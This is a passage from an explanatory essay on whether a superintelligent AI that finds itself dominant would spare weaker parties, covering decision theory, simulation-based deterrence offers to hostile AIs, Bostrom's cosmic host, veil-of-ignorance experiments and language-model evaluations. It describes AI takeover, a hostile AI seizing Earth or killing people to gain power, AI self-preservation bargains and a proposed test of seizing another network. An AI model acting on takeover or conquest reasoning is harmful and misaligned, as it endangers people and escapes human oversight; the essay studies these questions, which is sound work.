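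The same distinction applies to evidence of dominance. Suppose the AI starts with even odds of being strong, and test results raise that chance to 0.9. With square-root utility, it should take everything if stronger parties would judge it only by what it does after seeing those results, but it should respect boundaries if they would judge it by its average behaviour across all the results it might have seen. The repair that protects an AI from a foolish prior could therefore also lead it to stop respecting boundaries, depending on how others predict its behaviour. No one has yet proved a tiling theorem for an agent of this kind.

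### A mistake the AI would correct

Demski and colleagues treat tiling as a test of rationality, because a decision theory that recommends switching to a different one is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory fails the test because it recommends switching to "son of CDT". By this standard, a dominant AI that follows UDT and leaves the 20 units alone is making no mistake. But passing the test shows only that the AI approves of its own decision theory, and an AI that follows UDT and conquers others could pass too.

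Under Binmore's definition of utility, economists work out an agent's utilities from its choices. An AI that knows it is strong and still leaves the 20 units alone has therefore shown that it doesn't prefer 100 units to 80 in that situation. On this view, the utilities in the table are wrong, so the AI isn't sacrificing 1.06 units of utility. This assumes the restraint is a settled preference, but it might be a habit the AI would rather not have.

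Gauthier later proposed a compromise in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan only as long as you expect to do better by continuing than if you had never adopted it. An AI passes this test if people gave it power because they could see that it would show restraint, since it would have had much less without the policy. An AI that was strong from the start fails, because it has 80 units with the policy and would have had 100 without it. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but it allows the AI to drop the policy in just the case where its victims have no other protection.

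Three kinds of AI would leave the weak party alone as long as they could not change their own code, but they differ in what they would give up for the chance to remove their restraint. A causal reasoner whose training left it with a habit of restraint would see the habit as a fault and give up as much as 20 units to remove it. An AI that follows UDT from an even-odds prior would not give up anything, and neither would one that had come to dislike crossing boundaries.

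## An AI that can never be sure it is dominant

No AI can observe that nobody stronger than itself exists. It can see that it controls the machines, that people can't stop it and that space shows no sign of other civilisations. But it would see the same things if someone had built the scene to find out how it behaves, or if an older civilisation were still on its way. Even after using all its evidence, it can still have a small doubt that it is dominant. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously may have a selfish reason to spare weaker parties, whatever it would have chosen before it learned its strength.

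Suppose an AI with linear utility seems to control a million planets and would have to give up one of them to leave people alone. It thinks its world might be a test. If so, its planets are worthless simulations, and whoever runs the test will give it 1,000 real planets if it leaves people alone and none if it doesn't.

| AI's choice | Real planets if the world is real | Real planets if the world is a test |
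|---|---|---|
| Spare people | 999,999 | 1,000 |
| Take everything | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If *ε* is the chance that the world is a test, sparing people is the better choice when

$$1{,}000\,\varepsilon > 1-\varepsilon$$

A 0.1% chance of the prize is just enough to justify the sacrifice. The judge watches what the AI does and rewards it afterwards, so the AI's conduct causally affects how it is treated, and a causal reasoner could accept the argument as readily as an agent that follows UDT. The argument also works for an AI with linear utility, because the prize can be far larger than the sacrifice. But the sacrifice has to be small, since an AI would need a prize of about 20,000 units to give up 20 units for the same 0.1% chance.

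### Simulating hostile AIs

In a series of blog posts that includes *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Rolf Nelson proposed creating this doubt on purpose, so that a rogue AI would let you live even though you have no power over it.

In Nelson's main example, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed, but Bob would accidentally build an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, and nobody can tell beforehand which of them is competent. Alice announces that if she gets the job, her friendly AI will run a copy of Bob's AI in a simulated world and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had been chosen. If the copy seizes control but leaves people reasonably free, it will keep its reward. Otherwise the friendly AI will switch it off. Alice and Bob then toss a coin for the job.

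When Bob's AI starts up, it can't tell who won the toss. Taking everything is worth 1 to it if Bob won and 0 if Alice did, while sparing people is worth 0.999 either way, so it should spare them if it puts the chance of being in Alice's simulation above 0.001. The AI gives more weight to simpler explanations of what it sees, so the plan works as long as the simulation takes no more than about ten extra bits to describe.

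Nelson presents this as a possible last line of defence, with a small but not negligible chance of success. It could fail if the AI destroyed the world before it thought about simulations, or if its makers had programmed it to assume that its world is real. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga had reached a similar conclusion about a human villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him that will be tortured unless it surrenders. Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

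Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2018) builds on Nelson's idea and addresses the AI directly. It argues that simulations can contain further simulations, so an AI doesn't know how many levels of testing lie above it. Seeing through one test would not prove that it had reached the real world.

### The oldest superintelligence

In Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written around 2012, an AI comes to doubt its dominance without any human planning it. A new superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up in a universe that is already 12.8 billion years old. It concludes that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind, and that one even a few days older could crush it. It designs terrible weapons to bargain with, then simulates the oldest superintelligence to negotiate its own surrender.

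The simulated elder is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, and when it wakes up, it has no more reason than the others to think it is. It can't find out by looking, because light takes time to travel. If two civilisations a thousand light years apart are at about the same stage, each may already have built a superintelligence that the other can't yet see. The two negotiators agree that the stronger will always spare the weaker.

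The elder then demands that 9-tsiak also spare any living species that might one day build a superintelligence, and threatens to destroy any superintelligence that has not promised to do this. The elder itself exists only because nobody wiped out its makers. This deal is much better for a town of people than a pact among the strong, because it protects them for what they might build.

One reader of the story objects that 9-tsiak already exists, whatever it decides. It could make peace with the superintelligences it meets and conquer every species that has not yet built one, which would also prevent new rivals. This objection seems right unless an older power really is watching and would punish 9-tsiak. Another reader points out that an AI with linear utility would prefer a 50.001% chance of the whole universe to a guaranteed half. The story's bargain is therefore more fragile than the test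 with 1,000 planets, because it offers the AI only survival with part of what it might have won.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns Nelson's idea into an offer. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, then spreads through much of the universe. Humanity could use a small part of its resources to simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of these simulations, a hostile AI takes over. If it spares the people there, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets; otherwise, it can expect at most a server to run on.

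To earn the planets, the AI has to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI in the real world that accepts the offer will probably discover later that nobody was testing it, but by then the change to its code will bind it. Unlike the dominant AI that UDT requires to leave 20 units alone, this AI has a reason to bind itself at the time, because any simulators would check whether it had done so.

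An AI in the real world gives up one planet and a simulated one gains 10, so the offer is worth taking if the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The simulators can raise that chance by running more simulations. If one civilisation in 100 succeeds and simulates 1,000 takeovers, there are 99 real takeovers for every 1,000 simulated ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think it has a 91% chance of being in a simulation. A single simulation with a prize of 10,000 planets would appeal just as much to an AI that only compared expected gains and losses. Matolcsi prefers many simulations because a young AI might not reason so strictly, and would take the offer more seriously if it were probably in a simulation.

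The offer also depends on whether the survivors would honour it. One commenter compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all future wealth on comic books, which the adult will ignore. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of that wealth on comic books. The AI can't be sure whether the survivors would keep their promise, but it could accept the offer even if it thought the chance they would was only one half.

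### Whether the AI could tell

Soares thinks a superintelligence would recognise the real world when it reached it. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run. It would also be the first world with a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist. The AI could make brilliant trades on the stock market and study the response, which would be hard to fake without running a great many human minds. It could also factor enormous numbers, which would prove that it had a lot of computing power.

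These are strong arguments against any simulation that people could build today. Matolcsi accepts this, but relies on descendants who control whole galaxies and could tamper with the AI's sensors. If computer simulations weren't good enough, these descendants could set aside real planets, let life evolve there, and surround them with fake stars. The AI also has to decide early, and it breaks the terms if it first tests whether its world is real.

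When Soares claimed that a superintelligence could push a probability below one in 10<sup>24</sup>, he was discussing whether people had correctly foreseen what an AI would do. The claim is quite believable in that case, because the AI could examine those people's brains and records. It is harder to accept when the question is whether the AI is in a simulation, since the simulators would control the evidence.

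A second difficulty is that an AI could suspect a test without knowing how to pass it. Soares sees no reason why simulators would reward kindness to people, when they might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that Earth's own descendants are the most obvious candidates to run a simulation of the moment when Earth builds its first powerful AI. Publishing the offer strengthens this guess by showing the AI that at least some humans wanted to make it. The reply is reasonable, but it works only if such descendants exist somewhere.

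### Offers and threats

In one version that Soares considers, people ask the AI for half the universe. They promise to use their half to run many copies of it, and to pay it for its generosity. If the AI gives up half, it keeps 0.5 of the universe and people later pay it perhaps 0.01, for a total of 0.51, which is less than the 1 it gets by taking everything, so it takes everything. People can't bribe the AI with less than it gave them, however many copies they run. Matolcsi agrees, and avoids the problem by having other people pay, in worlds where humanity succeeded without the AI's help. These people would also be asking for one planet and offering ten.

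Another version targets an AI that cares only about its own sensations. Survivors would run huge numbers of copies of it and cut off the reward of any that betrayed people. Soares calls this a threat because the survivors would spend resources to make the AI worse off, purely to change its behaviour. Soares expects a sophisticated AI to ignore it, just as an FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer. To make the threat credible, people would have to carry it out even if they knew it would never work.

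Nelson's plan to switch off the copy looks like a threat in this sense. Matolcsi tries to offer only benefits, so that a simulated AI is glad to have been created even if it refuses the deal. Soares isn't persuaded that this works for an AI that cares about its own experiences, since many simulated copies with modest lives would still lower the average quality of those experiences.

A commenter points out that a victorious AI could also run simulations of its younger self and reward the copies that took everything, to reassure the original that conquest was safe. Matolcsi thinks people would outbid it. Rewarding the copies takes far more resources than simulating them, and someone who loves the people on Earth may gladly give up 10 planets to save one, whereas an AI with linear utility would lose by giving up more than one planet to recover one.

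### Whether there would be anyone to pay

Soares's most serious objection is that humanity may hardly ever succeed. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, and the branches have different weights. The survivors who would give up resources to save us would live in other branches. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20% of branches by weight, because the result may already be nearly certain without our knowing which it is. If success would have taken 75 lucky quantum coin tosses in a row, the survivors' branches would have so little weight that trading away all their matter couldn't get the losers a single star.

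Matolcsi replies that the relevant branches could have separated from ours 200 years ago rather than today, as long as people there faced a similar danger and thought of a similar offer. A commenter adds that Soares's existence depended on quantum chance a few decades ago. If his existence lowered the risk of disaster by even one part in ten billion, the successful branches have vastly more weight than 75 coin tosses would leave them. Soares agrees that going back 50 years would very likely be enough. But people who branched off so long ago would have many other doomed populations to rescue, and might not choose us.

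The two then began to draw up a bet for judges to decide, and Soares conceded some points before they had finished. Soares had argued that survivors couldn't work out which civilisations had died and would waste resources on imaginary ones. Survivors could instead watch for real aliens in their own region who were about to launch a hostile AI. Soares now accepts that hostile AIs should take a convincing offer of this kind, and that a more than negligible share of aliens might hand over resources because of such a bargain.

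Soares still thinks the simulation adds nothing. Aliens could buy the makers from an AI for one star and give the makers another, instead of hiding and then paying the AI two stars for giving its makers one. Whether people survived would then depend mostly on what the aliens wanted with them, and Soares expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

### Doubting logic itself

An AI might be able to prove that creatures like humans always lose to their AIs. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) tries to show that even this AI could doubt its own dominance. Simulators can't change mathematics, but they could edit the minds of those inside a simulation so that false mathematics always seemed to work. In particular, they could instill false beliefs about "Kingmaker Logic", the post's name for the logical facts that determine who ends up in power.

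For example, the simulators might create a world ruled by a group of old women who have mastered magic. Whenever the women reason about the universe from first principles, the simulators make them believe it is mathematically proven that magic exists. If the women treat the powerless kindly, the simulators bring them into the real world and give them great wealth. If not, the women become ordinary citizens there. A superintelligence that seems to have proved its own supremacy could be in the same position.

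One commenter doubts that a civilisation with no fear of hostile AI would ever run such tests. The author replies that any conflict in which one side fears losing completely would provide a motive. The post suggests that a kind ruler's prize might be a googolplex times more paperclips than the AI's own universe could hold. With a prize that large, almost any probability is enough, but this makes the argument less convincing, because a similarly tiny chance that the judges reward conquest would count just as much.

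Matolcsi, commenting on the post, asks how the AI could know which weaker beings its judges care about. Those beings might be humans, octopuses, or crystal people who hate to see rocks broken. The judges may care about beings who already exist, or they may want the AI to create new ones. An AI that trusts its own logic can start with the simplest guesses, but one that doubts logic itself has no reason to think simple guesses are more likely to be right.

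The post answers that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, because the 10<sup>22</sup> stars within reach leave room for everyone. Matolcsi points out that there is no longer enough room if "agent" and "existing" can mean almost anything. Matolcsi would start with deals between branches that separated when ChatGPT came out, where the parties can make good guesses about each other, and then include more parties. This seems much more workable, but it means giving up the claim that the AI has to be kind to everyone.

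### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a new superintelligence should try to work out what the most powerful beings in existence would expect of it. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) calls these beings the cosmic host, whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences or a god. Civilisations that never meet could still share norms, for instance because each suspects that another is simulating it.

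Bostrom compares a newcomer to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker has reason to learn what the senior manager wants, even if they never deal with each other directly. Bostrom guesses that the host's norms include not harming anything the host probably cares about, cooperating where everyone can gain, and being modest. Rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into your house is a way to "play C with the great unknown", where C is the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma.

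Bostrom thinks the powerful have more influence over what becomes a norm, a view uncomfortably close to that of the Athenians in Thucydides. But he also thinks the host's morality might still require some care for those who are weak through bad luck, and that cosmic cooperation is worth some effort if it has "even a small chance" of working.

The host's norms might also conflict with human interests. Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, and that caring only about our own species may be selfish. An AI that followed such norms would protect humanity only as far as the host wanted it to, and it would have to work out what the host wanted without having encountered it.

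Experiments in 2026 tested whether language models would act on such norms. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* (2026) describes six simulated delegates with different ethical views who wrote constitutions for an AI. One delegate represented the cosmic host and held between 0% and 90% of the vote. Models then faced 30 dilemmas in which the host's norms and ordinary AI safety reasoning led to different answers. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports that a constitution could steer Gemini towards the host's norms, while Anthropic's models kept prioritizing local human interests and OpenAI's kept prioritizing the reduction of suffering. Gemini remained easy to steer when the constitution left out aliens and simulations and kept only reasoning close to UDT. Most of the tests had only three runs, but the differences between models suggest that an AI's training may affect whether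 it follows the host's norms more than the argument does.

### How much the argument could secure

The shares proposed in this debate are all far smaller than half the universe. Nelson's AI gives up 0.1% of what it could have had, and Nelson suggests that humanity promise at most one part in 100,000 of its future resources in return. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* gives a hoped-for share of 0.0000001% of the universe, which would still be about ten trillion stars.

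Matolcsi asks the AI to spare one planet, but the AI could lose more than that planet by doing so. The quickest way to start expanding into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, so leaving people alone could delay the expansion. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that about one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year. Allowing for rival aliens as well, Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in a hundred million from a year's delay, and thinks enough people would contribute to make up for the loss.

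An AI that wants only to survive might give up almost everything else. Matolcsi would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values and promised to protect it. If the AI only spared people, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed them, at most 25%. Such an AI has little use for distant galaxies, so it would lose almost nothing by handing them over.

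Soares doubts the argument could secure even one star for people, but concedes that an AI might leave them an asteroid, or a few kilograms of computing hardware on which they could live as software. Soares's main answer is still "oblivion" when asked what people should expect after a hostile takeover.

Even Matolcsi's planet might have far fewer people. The simulators would reduce the prize for every person the AI killed while taking over, but that would do little to deter an AI rushing to seize control before anyone could stop it. Matolcsi thinks such an AI probably wouldn't drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea for no reason, but would use them on the United States if that helped it gain power.

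## What people and language models choose when their position is hidden

Harsanyi and Rawls used argument to predict what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and they reached different conclusions. Since the 1980s, researchers have put people in a similar position to see what they choose. Some have also checked whether people stand by their choice after learning where they ended up, as a dominant AI would have to.

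### Groups choosing how to share income

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 experiments with students at three North American universities and one in Warsaw. In most of them, five students discussed four rules for distributing income and tried to agree on one. The rules were to maximise the lowest income (which Rawls recommended), maximise the average income (which Harsanyi recommended), maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income (a floor), or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the richest and the poorest. In the basic version, the experimenters then picked an income distribution that fitted the group's rule and gave each student a random place in it.

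Of the 83 groups that had to agree unanimously, 76 did. The seven that failed were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters ended the session at the first deadlock. Among the 81 groups that settled on a rule, 78% chose a floor, ten chose the highest average, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. The floors at the North American universities averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above the poverty level of $10,000. In Warsaw the average was about $19,700.

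Some students wanted insurance. One was confident of earning well outside the experiment but didn't know what skills it would reward, so wanted a guarantee of something. Others cared about the poorest people. One of them wanted to be rich, but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

A floor differs somewhat from boundary respect because it protects a minimum rather than whatever someone already holds. In the 100-unit game, a floor of 10 units would let the strong party take half of the weak party's 20, and a floor of 30 would require it to hand over 10. Still, the students' choice resembles the idea of firmly protecting only a basic stock of resources.

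### Living under the rule

In 28 of the experiments, the students then worked for pay. When they considered the rules, they had known that their income would depend on a task, but not what the task was. They had to correct spelling mistakes in dense prose by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Pay rose steeply with the number of mistakes found, from $1 for four to $19 for 12. After each of three rounds, the experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring everyone else up to the floor. Eighteen groups had chosen their own rule, while the experimenters had imposed a floor on the other ten.

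Support for a floor hardly changed. Of 105 students who worked under one, 68 ranked it first before the work began and 66 did at the end. Those who paid more in tax than they received were about as satisfied after the last round (4.00) as before the first (3.98).

The experimenters collected the taxes automatically, so no student could keep or break a promise. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore measured approval of a rule that somebody else enforced, as the all-powerful ruler does in Binmore's theory. Students could hold something back only by working less, and taxpayers didn't do that. In groups that had chosen their rule, taxpayers made 7.5 corrections in the first round and 8.3 in the last, while students who received transfers improved from 3.7 to 5.4. When the experimenters imposed the rule, the recipients did not improve. Having a say seems to have mattered mostly to the people the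 rule protected.

### When the veil favours crossing a boundary

Veil reasoning can also make people more willing to sacrifice someone. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested it on several kinds of moral dilemma. Participants first said what they would selfishly want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. A control group judged the ordinary version without doing the exercise first.

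*How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (Suttie, 2019) describes a dilemma in which taking one hospital patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. People who had first imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the patient were significantly more willing to take the oxygen away. The exercise also made people more likely to approve of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

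In another choice, participants could send $200 to an American charity that would cure one person of blindness or to an Indian charity that would cure two. The researchers carried out one randomly selected decision with real money. According to Marketplace (2020), the veil group had first imagined having a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians. This group chose the Indian charity more often than the other participants did.

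The exercise involves arithmetic and imagining other people's positions as well as impartiality, so an experiment with 735 people tried to separate their effects. Participants considered a driverless car that must either swerve and kill its passenger or drive on and kill nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, while a comparison group imagined a nine in ten chance. Both groups did arithmetic and imagined other people's positions, but the veil group was afterwards more likely to approve of programming cars to swerve.

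When people have equal odds of being anyone, they favour whatever saves the most lives, as they would if they were following Harsanyi's formula. They do so even when it means taking oxygen from a patient who is already using it or pushing someone off a bridge, which is a very clear intrusion. This counts against the expectation that ignorance produces respect for boundaries. An AI that used the same exercise might decide to cross a boundary whenever enough was at stake.

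Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, asked people about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The table shows the share of participants in the larger of two studies who thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

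| Participant's age | Without the veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The exercise removed the difference between age groups, even though the participants knew their own age throughout. Only 37 people over 60 completed it and passed the comprehension checks, but the change was still large with everyone included (from 33% to 55%). Impartial reasoning can therefore influence people even after they know their own position. However, none of these people was competing for a ventilator, so they gave up nothing by agreeing that a younger patient should have it.

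### Choosing again after learning one's place

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) gave participants more to lose, in five online studies with 2,508 people in the United Kingdom. Each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, from fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were human. An AI assistant could either help those with the sparsest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Each participant chose which rule the assistant would follow, either with or without knowing which field was theirs.

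In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. The fifth showed no clear effect. It presented each rule's results in charts but called the rules only "Principle A" and "Principle B".

After the harvest, each participant learned of a new, randomly chosen field and said which rule they would want for another round. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited from it, now had a dense field and would lose under that rule. In the second study, 66% of these participants who had first chosen behind the veil kept the rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. The veil didn't have this effect on people who had chosen to collect the most trees and then got a sparse field. Among them, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their rule.

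Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the position of an AI that discovers it is strong. But about a third of the veil group dropped the rule once it would put them at a disadvantage, and even that disadvantage was hypothetical because nobody played another round. The comparison with the informed group may also exaggerate the veil's effect. The informed participants already knew they had a sparse field when they chose to help the worst-off, so many were probably just helping themselves and had no commitment to abandon.

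In the fourth study, the researchers told participants that the rest of the group were bots. People behind the veil were still more likely than informed participants to choose help for the worst-off, but the two groups did not clearly differ in how often they stuck to their choices. With only 253 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. People might stick to such choices partly because they believe someone real will benefit.

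Weidinger and colleagues also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. In the first three studies, veil participants who mentioned fairness were also more likely to keep their rule when it put them at a disadvantage. This weakens the analogy with a selfish AI, which would choose respect as insurance, because the people who chose a protective rule and kept it seem to have cared much more about fairness.

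### What language models say about decision theory

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released DTBench, a dataset about Newcomb-like problems. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers and test how well a model reasons. The other 130 test its attitudes, such as whether it would leave the second box in Newcomb's problem. Anthropic has published an index of conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can practically check, and it includes DTBench's reasoning questions. In the original tests, more capable models were more likely to leave the second box, but those models are now long out of date.

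*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a question about Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. If seeing the money would tempt her to take both boxes, the mask would serve as a self-imposed veil of ignorance.

Recent models mostly favour theories close to UDT, at least when asked. In early 2026, seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all said they would leave the second box. Later that year, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as correct in all 100 answers.

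These answers may be partly habit. An informal test of the earlier models cut the possible prize in the closed box from $1,000,000 to $1,001 and kept $1,000 in the second box. With a 99% accurate predictor, leaving the second box then yields about $991 on average, and taking both yields about $1,010. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 changed their answers, but Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini did not. Grok worked out roughly these averages and still left the second box. A model might have learned from its training text that leaving the box is the sophisticated answer without being able to apply the reasoning to an unfamiliar case, such as finding that it is the stronger of two networks.

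### What models do

Training can change both a model's behavior and its stated views. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets two points and the other loses one.

Before training, the model often cooperated on the grounds that a copy of it would probably reason the same way. The researchers then scored each answer by how well it would do against the others in its batch, and reinforced those that beat the batch's average. Within a batch, a defecting answer always scores at least as well as a cooperative one, so the training favoured defection, even though the model would have scored higher if all its answers had been cooperative.

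The effect went beyond these games. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely to answer that causal decision theory is correct. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and two changed the other way.

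An AI that reasons causally has no reason to accept the argument that it might have been weak. Developers who train copies of a model to compete could therefore unintentionally make it less receptive to this argument. This experiment used games designed to make the effect easy to see, and the effect could be much weaker in ordinary training.

More hopefully, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. It measures similarity on the Newcomb-like questions by how often two agents give the same answer. Two agents answering at random would match about 34% of the time, so only a rate well above that indicates much similarity. Like Hofstadter's superrationality, cooperation based on similarity may do little for a town of people, who may reason very differently from the AI. Even two models that agree on nearly every question as equals might behave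 differently if one became dominant.

### Testing a model that learns it is strong

A more direct experiment would let a model choose a rule, tell it that it is strong, and then give it a chance to break the rule. The model could run one of two simulated mining networks and choose a rule for both before learning whether its own has 80 units or 20. It would then learn that it has 80 and get working controls for seizing the other network's 20. Researchers would record both what it said it would do and what it did with the controls.

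In other runs, experimenters would tell the model its position before it chose, to show how much of its restraint came from not knowing. Many models would probably leave the other network alone anyway, because their developers have trained them to be considerate. The model would therefore need a goal that seizing the other network would clearly serve, such as producing as much copper as possible.

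In some runs, deleting the earlier choice from the text the model can see would also help, because a model that can read its own promise might keep it just to be consistent. An agent that really followed UDT wouldn't need the reminder, because it could work out the same policy again.

The researchers could also replace the weaker network with a town that could never have been the stronger party. A model that spared the network and robbed the town would be acting as UDT recommends for a selfish agent. If it spared both, concern for others would be a more likely explanation, although it might also have guessed it was being tested.

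### What developers write down

Developers can ask a model to show restraint without waiting for it to work out a reason. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have, Anthropic includes veils of ignorance among the ideals that can help with ethical judgement, and also asks Claude to honour existing boundaries.

Training a model on guidance like this tries to give it the disposition directly. For this to work, the model has to adopt the guidance and keep it through later training, but it doesn't need to have been ignorant of its power or to believe that a stronger party would treat it better for showing restraint. In the 2026 experiments with cosmic-host constitutions, some models were much easier to steer with a written document than others, and Kimi's change of view suggests that training for a different purpose could undo some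 of the guidance's effect.
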